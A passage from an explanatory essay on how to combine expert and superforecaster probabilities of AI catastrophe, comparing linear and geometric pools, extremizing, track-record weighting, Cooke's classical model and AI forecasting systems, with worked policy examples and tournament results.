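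Someone who says the insider and outsider are equally credible can't use the label "insider" to justify trusting the smaller number. They need another reason to think that people who give extreme probabilities tend to know more. That's plausible for well-calibrated forecasters, who need good evidence to move far from 50%, but less so for people who have never had feedback on forecasts of one in 10,000.

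### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded from 2011. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules using forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 events. Their formula, which extremizes (moves the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1), beat several widely used rules. The geometric pool without extremizing also did better than the average probability and the median.

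A companion study, *Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014), covers more questions. It had 2,365 forecasters and 166 questions, such as whether Japan's Nikkei index would finish at or above 9,500 on a given day. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Counting each question equally, a method that smoothed log-odds over time without extremizing scored 0.089, and a smoothed average of probabilities scored 0.102. The log-odds method scored better on short, medium and long questions, even though the researchers had tuned only the probability method on past results. The two methods also smoothed forecasts differently, so using log-odds may not explain the whole gap.

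Results from the public forecasting site Metaculus are similar. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric pool had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the average probability 0.122. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Weighting by recency improved accuracy about twice as much as switching from averaging probabilities to averaging log-odds.

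Other comparisons are less favourable to averaging log-odds. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, compared methods on two sets of geopolitical forecasts and one set in which 25 participants predicted whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science would replicate. Averaging probabilities was among the worst methods on at least two of four measures in every set, but averaging log-odds was mediocre on the replication questions, except in calibration. The Brier scores of all the methods were so close that the researchers doubted they justified a firm ranking. In David Seaver's 1978 experiment, groups of four answered general-knowledge questions, and the linear and geometric pools performed about equally well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that averaging log-odds didn't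 consistently beat averaging probabilities when combining repeated runs of an AI forecaster.

These results give the geometric pool a small advantage on ordinary questions. They are much weaker evidence about rare events, because almost none of the forecasts were very low. Participants in the 166-question study gave probabilities to two decimal places, and the researchers replaced every 0% with 1% and every 100% with 99%. The Metaculus comparison also covered only probabilities from 1% to 99%, and Seaver's covered 5% to 95%. The events themselves were not rare either. In the three sets that Hanea and colleagues used, between 19% and 52% of the events or claims turned out to be true.

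The 1% floor would have changed the decision about the example policy. Expressed as probabilities to two decimal places, the panel's forecasts of 0.01% and 0.1% both round to zero, so the researchers would have entered them as 1%. The geometric pool would then be 3.9%, and the government would adopt the rule. The tournaments therefore tested a version of the geometric pool in which no forecast could be more extreme than 99 to 1. They provide no evidence that the difference between 0.01% and 1% should have as much influence as the unrestricted version gives it.

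A tournament of the same size with rarer events wouldn't have helped much. If 69 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 50% chance that none did, and if each had a 0.1% chance, that would rise to 93%. Finding out which pooling rule works at such low probabilities would take thousands of resolved questions, all similar enough to AI catastrophe for the results to apply.

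### Zeros and very small answers

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one forecast of 0% makes the geometric pool 0% whatever everyone else says. If the lowest forecaster on the example panel answered 0% instead of 0.01%, the government would reject every policy against the catastrophe, however cheap. Adding a thousand forecasters who answered 50% wouldn't change this, and neither would cutting the lowest forecaster's weight to a millionth. Similarly, one forecast of 100% makes the pool 100%, and if one person says 0% and another says 100%, the pool is undefined.

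This veto is sometimes right. Pettigrew and Weisberg discuss an argument by Baccelli and Stewart about two people who each see one of two coin tosses. The first sees heads on toss one, and the second sees tails on toss two. Each gives zero probability to the sequences they have ruled out, and the geometric pool correctly puts all the probability on heads-tails. The linear pool leaves two thirds of it on sequences that one of them knows to be impossible. But a forecaster who says there is no chance of an AI catastrophe, as some participants in the XPT did, hasn't seen evidence that rules one out, and may just be rounding a small probability to zero.

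Researchers usually replace zeros before averaging. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues used 1%, and they cite earlier work that used 2% and other work that discarded any forecast outside the range from 0.1% to 99.9%. Their results barely depended on the choice. On the example panel, with a zero in place of the lowest forecast, the choice determines the policy:

| Treatment of the zero | Geometric pool | Example policy |
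|---|---|---|
| Leave it as zero | 0% | Reject |
| Replace it with one in a million | 0.4% | Reject |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 1.6% | Reject |
| Replace it with 1% | 2.5% | Adopt |
| Replace it with 2% | 2.9% | Adopt |
| Discard the forecaster | 3.2% | Adopt |

The linear pool stays between 12.2% and 12.6% for every replacement in the table, and is also 12.2% if the zero remains.

Replacing zeros still leaves the geometric pool sensitive to tiny positive answers. If the lowest forecaster changes her answer to one in a billion, the pool falls from 1.0% to 0.1%. To cancel out her change, the forecaster at 50% would have to move to 99.999%. Entering one in a billion takes only a few extra keystrokes, and analysts can't tell from the number alone whether the forecaster has a strong argument or no feel for small probabilities.

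Critics of the geometric pool use the example of a guest in a rented flat. One surveyor says there is a 50% chance that the building will collapse tonight, and another says the chance is one in ten trillion. The geometric pool is about one in three million, so a guest who relied on it would stay. The linear pool is 25%, so a guest who relied on that would leave. Leaving seems wise, but a defender of the geometric pool can answer that both surveyors' figures are absurd. Even dangerous buildings usually stand for years, and nobody could have evidence for a probability as low as one in ten trillion. A guest who doesn't believe the second surveyor should disregard that estimate rather than look for a formula that limits its effect.

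The same defence works less well for AI, where nobody has a collapse rate to check the forecasts against. It also doesn't cover careless answers near the middle of the scale, which distort the linear pool more than the geometric pool. Suppose four forecasters say 1% and a fifth writes 50% to mean "no idea". The fifth answer raises the linear pool from 1% to 10.8%, but the geometric pool only to 2.5%. Both results are above the example policy's threshold, but the geometric pool is much closer to the 1% given by the four informed forecasters.

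Defenders of the geometric pool now treat it as a default with exceptions. They would average probabilities when the numbers come from models with incompatible assumptions, such as one that assumes advanced AI will grow out of today's methods and another that assumes it will come from emulating brains. They would extremize when a group has a record of underconfidence. They would also remove badly calibrated outliers before averaging, or use the median if they can't identify them. For AI catastrophe, this last exception leaves much of the original dispute unresolved. If the government drops the forecaster at 0.01% from the example panel, the geometric pool is 3.2% and the government adopts the rule. If it drops the forecaster at 50% instead, the pool is 0.3% and the government rejects the rule. Neither forecaster has a record on such questions that would show which one is the outlier.

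## The case for extremizing

The median, the linear pool and the geometric pool always fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, but when forecasters know different things, the right answer can lie outside that range. Suppose two doctors each run a different test on the same patient for the disease that 0.1% of people have. Each test is ten times as likely to be positive in someone with the disease as in someone without it, and both come back positive. Each doctor knows only her own result, so each says 1%. Someone who knew both results, and knew that the tests were independent, would multiply the odds by ten twice, from 1:999 to 100:999, and say 9.1%. Neither doctor has made a mistake, but any average of their answers is still 1%.

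Extremizing is meant to correct for this, usually by pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. For example, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 turns a pooled probability of 70% into 78% and one of 30% into 22%.

### How much evidence the forecasters share

Suppose *n* forecasters start from the same prior, with log-odds *L*, and each then sees some evidence. Forecaster *i*'s log-odds become *ℓᵢ* = *L* + *eᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is the weight of that forecaster's evidence. If everyone saw the same evidence, the average log-odds already include all of it and need no correction.

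At the other limit, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's once we know whether the event will happen. In that case, someone who had seen all the evidence would add all the weights to the prior.

*L* + *e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ = (*ℓ*₁ + … + *ℓ*ₙ) − (*n* − 1)*L*

Each forecaster's log-odds already include the prior, so their sum counts it *n* times, and the last term removes the extra copies. We get the same answer by starting at the prior and going *n* times as far as the geometric pool does. Both limits are therefore cases of one formula:

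extremized log-odds = *L* + *d* × (average log-odds − *L*)

The factor *d* is 1 when the evidence is all shared and *n* when it is all independent. If the prior is 50%, *L* is zero and this becomes the usual formula.

Someone pooling a survey rarely knows where the panel lies between these limits. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor that does reasonably well whatever the overlap. In their example, a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see a different toss land heads, and each puts the chance of heads at 2/3. Together they have seen two heads, which supports an estimate of 3/4. Their average is 1/6 above the prior of 1/2 and the right answer is 1/4 above it, so the right factor here is 1.5.

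For panels in general, Neyman and Roughgarden recommend moving the average forecast away from the prior by a factor of 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, approaching 1.73 as the panel grows. The factor stays low because a large one does badly when the experts share most of their evidence. With five experts, this method guarantees at least 41% of the improvement on the prior, measured in squared error, that someone with all the evidence could achieve. Simple averaging guarantees 34%, and no method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%. The 41% guarantee requires a strict version of the informational substitutes condition, and it applies to averages of the quantities themselves, such as growth rates or probabilities, but not to averages of log-odds.

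Tammet and colleagues work out the best extremizing factor for two forecasters who start from 50%. It is 2 if their evidence is independent, and 4 if each also reports only half the log-odds that evidence supports. In an example where each has one private observation and they share another, the best factor is 1.2. Even that factor leaves some error, because the right adjustment depends on what the observations were.

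Extremizing can also move the pooled forecast in the wrong direction when experts share only some of their evidence. Suppose five AI experts start from a 10% chance of catastrophe. They all know the same reassuring fact, which is ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, and each knows a different worrying fact, which is twice as likely if one is. Each expert doubles the odds, divides them by ten and says 2.2%. Someone who knew all six facts would double the odds five times, divide by ten and say 26%. Because the experts' answers are all below the 10% prior, extremizing away from it lowers the forecast further, to 1.0% with a factor of 1.5 and lower still with a larger factor.

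### Gains in accuracy

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why pooled forecasts tend to be too moderate. First, forecasters allow for evidence they don't have, as the doctors did. This affects the linear pool, the median and the geometric pool. Second, random error is lopsided near 0% and 100%, as supporters of averaging log-odds also point out. This distorts the linear pool but not the median, and arguably not the geometric pool. Comparing the linear pool with the median can therefore help separate the two effects. If the linear pool needs a larger extremizing factor, the lopsided error may explain the difference.

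For a rare event, the two explanations can require opposite corrections. Random error leads people to overestimate low probabilities, as *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes, so correcting for it lowers the pooled risk. But correcting for unshared evidence raises the pooled risk if the forecasters started from an even lower prior and moved up.

Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical events, and the extremizing factor with the best Brier score was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. That range is wide for a rare event. Extremizing the example panel's geometric pool by a factor of 1.16 gives a probability of 0.49%, while a factor of 3.92 gives about one in 63 million.

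Results from Metaculus are mixed. On the 847 questions in the earlier comparison, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 improved the geometric pool's Brier score only slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115. It worsened the average logarithmic penalty from 0.370 to 0.386, because that score penalizes confident mistakes more. Smaller factors did better on a later set of 899 questions. In the table, lower scores are better.

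| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 |
| Linear pool, extremized away from 50% by 1.60 | 0.112 |
| Geometric pool | 0.116 |
| Geometric pool, extremized away from 50% by 1.55 | 0.111 |
| Geometric pool, extremized away from 36% by about 1.7 | 0.106 |

Extremizing almost closes the gap between the linear and geometric pools. Much of the geometric pool's advantage on ordinary questions may therefore come from its more extreme answers rather than from averaging log-odds itself.

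The last row uses Neyman and Roughgarden's factor to push forecasts away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved yes. With the same factor but a starting point of 50%, the score was 0.111. Choosing a better starting point improved accuracy by as much as extremizing had. Nobody could have known the exact share in advance, though it had been fairly stable over time.

These gains may not last. The factors of 1.55 and 1.60 are the ones that worked best on these same questions, and unless forecasters are perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve their past scores. In a stricter test, the factor was fitted on the latest 100 questions and then used on new ones, and the results over about 200 questions were almost indistinguishable from those of the ordinary geometric pool. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% afterwards,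 so there was little left to correct. They can also see the community's current forecast, so one person's evidence soon influences everyone else's answers.

### Away from 50% or away from the prior

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, which makes a small risk much smaller. A factor of 1.5 lowers the example panel's geometric pool from 1.0% to 0.10%, and a factor of 2.5 lowers it to about 0.001%. The example policy would then save 0.1 or 0.001 units, respectively, for a price of 2 units, so the government would reject it in both cases.

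The same formula fails badly for the two doctors. Their evidence is independent, so the formula uses a factor of 2, but doubling the log-odds turns 1% into 0.01%. That would put the patient's estimated risk at a tenth of the general population's, even after two positive tests.

The right answer of 9.1% comes from moving away from the prior of 0.1%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2016) likewise describes extremizing as a move directly away from a prior probability. In support of this, Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging different, well-calibrated forecasts gives results that are too close to how often such events happen, which for rare events is far below 50%.

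Suppose the example panel's forecasters all started from a prior of 0.1%, or log-odds of −6.91. Their average log-odds of −4.58 are 2.32 higher. Multiplying this distance by 1.5 gives 3.49, and adding that to the prior gives −3.42, or 3.2%. Extremizing now triples the pooled risk, and the government adopts the policy, for an expected net gain of 1.2 units.

| Prior | Factor 1.5 | Factor 2.5 | Factor 5 (independent evidence) |
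|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10% | 0.001% | one in 9 billion |
| 10% | 0.31% | 0.03% | one in 1.4 million |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 25% | 99% |

All these figures come from the same five forecasts. The pooled risk rises as the prior falls because the same forecast then reflects more evidence of danger. A forecaster who says 10% has seen evidence favouring catastrophe by a factor of 111 if they started at 0.1%, and no evidence either way if they started at 10%. The government adopts the policy if the prior is below 0.26% with an extremizing factor of 1.5, or below 0.64% with a factor of 2.5.

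The linear pool is less sensitive to the prior. With a prior of 0.1%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for five experts moves the average from 12.2% to 18.6%. With a prior of 50%, the formula gives −7.8%, which isn't a probability and would have to be replaced with zero. But the government would adopt the policy with any prior below about 31%, so a dispute over whether the prior is 0.1% or 10% wouldn't affect its decision.

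### A prior for AI catastrophe

The 50% prior, which people sometimes defend as neutral for someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question, depends on how we list the outcomes. If we give equal probability to extinction, disempowerment and neither, the prior for catastrophe is 67%. An analyst who uses the usual formula also assumes that the forecaster at 0.01% began at even odds and then found evidence against catastrophe by a factor of 9,999, which is hard to believe.

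Human history suggests a much lower prior. Humans have survived for roughly 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, gives an extinction risk of about 0.03% for the next century. With that prior and a factor of 1.5, the example panel's risk is 5.4%. However, none of those centuries contained advanced AI, and no one could have survived to record an extinction. Human survival is also weak evidence about the chance of permanent disempowerment.

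Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that all events are unique in some way, so everything depends on how one defines the reference class. Someone who compares AI with earlier inventions will start with a prior near zero, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will start much higher.

Extremizing needs the prior that the forecasters actually used, which may differ from a reasonable prior even if everyone agrees on what a reasonable prior is. Suppose the panel started at 1%, the government thinks 0.1% would have been more sensible, and the panel's evidence roughly cancels out. The government should then end up close to 0.1%. If it instead enters 0.1% as the panel's prior, it gets 3.2%, because it has counted the panel's higher starting point as evidence.

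A survey could ask people what probability they would have given before they looked into AI, though few could answer reliably. It could also use the pooled answer from an earlier round as the prior for the next, and extremize only the change since then. Or it could take the prior from well-calibrated generalists who haven't studied the subject, and treat the experts' departures from it as evidence. The XPT had both groups, but they debated each other, so the generalists' final answers already reflect some of what the experts know.

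These methods may still not find a common prior. If the forecasters at 0.01% and 50% differ mainly because they started from different priors, the gap between them contains little evidence to combine. A wide spread of answers could therefore mean either that people have seen different evidence, which would justify a larger extremizing factor, or that they never shared a prior.

### Factors from geopolitical questions

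The tournaments' extremizing factors come from questions where using 50% as the starting point does limited harm. On Metaculus, 36% of events happened, so moving forecasts away from 50% usually meant moving them in roughly the right direction. For AI catastrophe, most plausible priors are far below 50%, and extremizing from 50% will move any forecast between the prior and 50% the wrong way, toward the prior.

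The size of the correction also depends on the original forecast. A factor of 1.5 lowers a 30% forecast by about a quarter, but lowers a 1% forecast by nine tenths. Tournament data mostly provide evidence about the smaller correction, because researchers often replaced or excluded forecasts below 1%.

There is also little reason to expect AI experts to resemble geopolitical forecasters in how much their information overlaps or how cautious they are. Many AI experts read the same papers and discuss the same arguments in public, which suggests an extremizing factor closer to 1. Neyman makes a similar point about medical tests. If one test is more likely to give a false positive when another does, treating the two as independent leads to an overreaction.

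The experts may also be overconfident, in which case the right factor could be below 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this anti-extremizing and discusses when it is appropriate. The choice of prior matters just as much here. With a prior of 50%, a factor of one half raises the example panel's geometric pool to 9.2%, and the government adopts the rule. With a prior of 0.1%, the same factor lowers the pool to 0.3%, and the government rejects the rule.

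## The case for weighting by track record

Equal weights make sense when nobody knows which forecasters to trust. If some forecasters have been right more often than others, a government has a reason to give their forecasts more weight. Track records only help set the weights, so the government still has to choose between the linear and geometric pools.

If the less worried members of the example panel have better records, the government could weight the forecasters 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%, from the lowest forecast to the highest. If the more worried members have better records, it could reverse the weights.

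| Weights, lowest forecast to highest | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | 6.2% | 0.25% |
| 10, 10, 20, 30, 30 | 18.2% | 4.0% |

With the linear pool, the government adopts the example policy whichever forecasters have the better record. With the geometric pool, it rejects the policy if the less worried forecasters have the better record and adopts it if the more worried ones do. The government would have to change the weights much more to reject the policy with the linear pool. Dropping the forecaster at 50% and weighting the other four equally still gives 2.8%. The average falls below the 2% threshold, to 0.37%, only if the government also drops the forecaster at 10%.

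### Turning accuracy into weights

A track record is useful only if the scoring rule rewards honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09 if she reports 10% and 0.10 if she reports zero. If the penalty were instead the distance between forecast and outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.18 for reporting 10% and only 0.10 for reporting zero. People who want influence over the pool would then learn to report small risks as zero.

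One way to convert scores into weights, from Raiffa's result, is to multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to whatever happened. This amounts to using the logarithmic score, and it concentrates the weights quickly. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to the actual outcome of every question and another gives 70%. After ten questions, their weights go from 50% each to 79% and 21%. After fifty, the better forecaster has 99.9%. These weights are correct if exactly one of them has the right model and the questions are independent. If both are partly right, the rule discards nearly everything the weaker forecaster knows.

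### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-developed alternative. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Experts first answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers they don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of asking experts in November about vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

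If those percentiles are right, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. Over *M* seed questions, the analyst compares these expected shares *p* with the observed shares *s*:

gap = 2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. The analyst approximates it with a chi-square distribution. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, for an expert with one value below the range, four in each middle interval and one above. An overconfident expert with three values below the range, two in each middle interval and three above scores about 0.002.

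An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with an even spread over the plausible range. For a percentage, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.21.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If the well-calibrated expert gives the wide ranges and the overconfident one the narrow ranges, the products are about 0.46 and 0.002, so the well-calibrated expert gets more than 99% of the weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, then uses the weights in a linear pool of the experts' distributions.

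### Performance on questions left out of the weighting

Analysts can seldom check the final forecasts, because people turn to expert judgment when the true answer is hard to observe. Instead, they test the method by holding out some seed questions, calculating weights from the rest, and scoring the weighted pool on the held-out questions. Robert Clemen, who first raised this issue, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used newer and better-documented studies, and performance weights did better in 26 of 33. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

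The performance-weighted pool scored higher than the equally weighted pool on the product of calibration and information because it was more informative. The weights mainly made its ranges narrower. On calibration alone, it averaged 0.43 on the held-out questions, against 0.54 for the equally weighted pool. Both are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

Performance weights also improved point predictions, though by less than the headline figure suggests. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted pool, but also 1.46 times as large as those from an equally weighted pool of the experts' full distributions. The weights therefore account for a factor of only about 1.13, and the rest comes from pooling full distributions instead of medians.

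Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration would have beaten the typical shuffled panel's in about half the studies, but it did so in 42 of 49. Some experts are better at judging their own uncertainty, at least across one set of questions from one field. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of the larger evaluations, but the data are public.

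Applying the model to AI catastrophe is harder. Hanea and Nane stress that nearly all experience with the model involves continuous quantities, such as infection counts or temperatures. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no questions, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions. Hanea and Nane also recommend asking seed questions in the same format as the real one, because skill at one type of task may not carry over to another. An analyst could ask AI experts for percentiles of next year's benchmark scores, but would then be using their skill at estimating ranges to weight their answers to a yes-or-no question about an unlikely event.

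A different problem with yes-or-no seed questions about unlikely events is that it takes many of them to reveal a forecaster's errors. If a forecaster says 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time, it would take about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the events happen and catching the mistake.

### Why superforecasters might deserve more weight

Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, which most AI experts lack. In 2011 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers in IARPA's four-year forecasting tournament. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that they grouped the most accurate 2% into teams and beat even the intelligence agencies' own analysts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for the superforecasters' pooled forecasts and 0.195 for ordinary participants'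 forecasts. This gap is larger than any between pooling formulas in the tournament and Metaculus comparisons.

Superforecasters' lack of specialist knowledge may be an advantage. Tetlock found that forecasters' habits of mind, such as readiness to revise their views, predicted accuracy better than expertise did. People also tend to study AI risk because they already think it is high. In the XPT, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A high estimate from a panel of experts may partly reflect who chose to join the field.

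This would matter for policy because the two groups disagree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster in the XPT put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%.

The superforecasters earned their record on precisely worded questions that mostly resolved within two years. It is an open question whether that skill extends to events that are decades away and have few comparable cases. The XPT partly tests this, because experts and superforecasters answered the same shorter-term questions.

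### Short-run accuracy in the XPT

On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters had no overall advantage. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individual forecasters in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

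The tie conceals opposite results on different subjects. On four AI benchmarks, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
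| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups expected far too much. In these examples, the experts predicted faster technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

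The choice of seed questions therefore determines how much weight each group gets. Using all 38 would leave the groups roughly equal. Using only the four AI results, with Raiffa's rule and each group treated as a single forecaster, would favour the experts. If the four results were independent, the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' would be multiplied by 65, so equal weights would become 98.5% and 1.5%. But rapid progress in language models was behind all four, so they aren't independent. If they amount to a single surprise, the factor would be between 2 and 4, and the experts would get between about 68% and 79% of the weight.

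Hanea and Nane advise drawing seed questions from the subject itself, which favours the AI questions. But predicting how quickly AI improves is only part of predicting a catastrophe. It helps experts forecast when powerful systems will arrive, and it is much less useful for forecasting whether people will be able to control them.

Weighting individuals rather than groups would have made little difference to the pooled risk. In any linear pool of *n* people,

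weighted average = plain average + *n* × covariance of weights and forecasts

If the weights depend on accuracy, and accuracy is unrelated to how worried forecasters are, the covariance between weights and forecasts is close to zero, so the weighted average is close to the plain one. The same holds for averages of log-odds. Since short-run accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk, weighting by it should have left the pooled risk roughly unchanged, unless the weights favoured a few people with extreme forecasts.

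Pooling the forecasts helped far more than choosing between the groups would have. The XPT medians outperformed individuals by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups.

### Predicting what others will say

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so as a substitute the XPT's organisers asked participants to predict other participants' forecasts and paid bonuses for accuracy. The idea is that someone who can predict how informed people will answer a question probably understands the question too. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this skill intersubjective accuracy, and found that people who had more of it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

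A government that weighted people by this measure would lower its estimate of the risk. However, the measure rewards knowing what the group thinks, and the group may be wrong. It may also favour people with typical views, because many people assume that others think as they do. On the example panel, where the median is 1%, a forecaster who says 50% and makes that assumption will greatly overestimate the median, while the forecaster who says 1% will get it right without any special insight. If most XPT participants gave low estimates, people with low estimates would have had the same advantage. To separate insight from conformity, researchers would need to show that people who predict others well are also more accurate on questions that resolve, including questions that most of the group gets wrong.

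### Good forecasters who disagree

Even a government that fully trusted track records would have to decide whose record to use. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters that has performed very well in competitions, is much more worried about AI than the typical superforecaster. Thirteen of its members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe happens before AI is advanced enough to attempt a takeover. The median XPT superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100.

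These are different events, since an AI system could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, so someone could hold both views consistently. But for that alone to explain a gap of nearly twelvefold, takeovers without mass deaths would have to be far more common than deadly ones. It seems more likely that the groups also disagree about the danger. Both groups were partly self-selected. Samotsvety's members may know more about AI, or people who were already worried may have been more willing to spend time on the question. We can't tell which from their past scores, because those come from questions on which worry about AI made little difference.

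### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could in principle answer many more questions than human forecasters can, and build up long records quickly. A public dispute over how well they forecast began in July 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander declared in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they had caught up with the best humans. Soon after, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasts. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

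Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores dated from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on teamwork and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself had warned that its statistical adjustment for the old baseline becomes less reliable with time. A commenter on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the comparison also favours the humans in one way, because it sets a single AI system against the median of a crowd, and medians usually beat individuals.

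A more serious concern is that a system can score well on market questions by copying the price it is shown, which reflects what human traders already think. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 ForecastBench forecasters did worse on market questions than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

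Live contests avoid the problem of an old baseline. Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots and scores the bots' average lead or deficit per question. The bots trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a deficit of 0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance, though professionals still took the top four individual places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the separate Summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. On ordinary short-run questions, the best systems are now about as good as top human forecasters.

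That record has the same limits as the superforecasters' when the question is AI catastrophe. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year, and AI did so. A system that does well on elections and interest rates may therefore be least reliable on the subject the government wants to consult it about. It would also have no useful market price to rely on, since nobody can collect a winning bet on human extinction.

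Governments also need to know what a policy would change. In the example policy, the rule's one-tenth cut in risk is an assumption. To estimate it, a forecaster must compare the risk with and without the rule. Alexander reports that when the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

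Language models can also serve as the panel. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines panels of models for estimating risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to such panels and finds that they give the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, partly because seed questions expose unreliable models. Models can answer far more seed questions than human experts will, but their scores on old questions may overstate their forecasting skill. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's experiments, warns that a model may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them while searching the web.

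Models trained on similar text and searching the same news also make many of the same mistakes, and weighting each model by its own accuracy doesn't correct for this. Suppose a government adds ten copies of one model to the example panel, each answering 1%, and weights every panel member equally. The linear pool falls from 12.2% to 4.7%. With 52 copies, the pool falls below 2% and the government rejects the policy, even though the other 51 copies add no information beyond the first.

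## The case for deciding without a pooled probability

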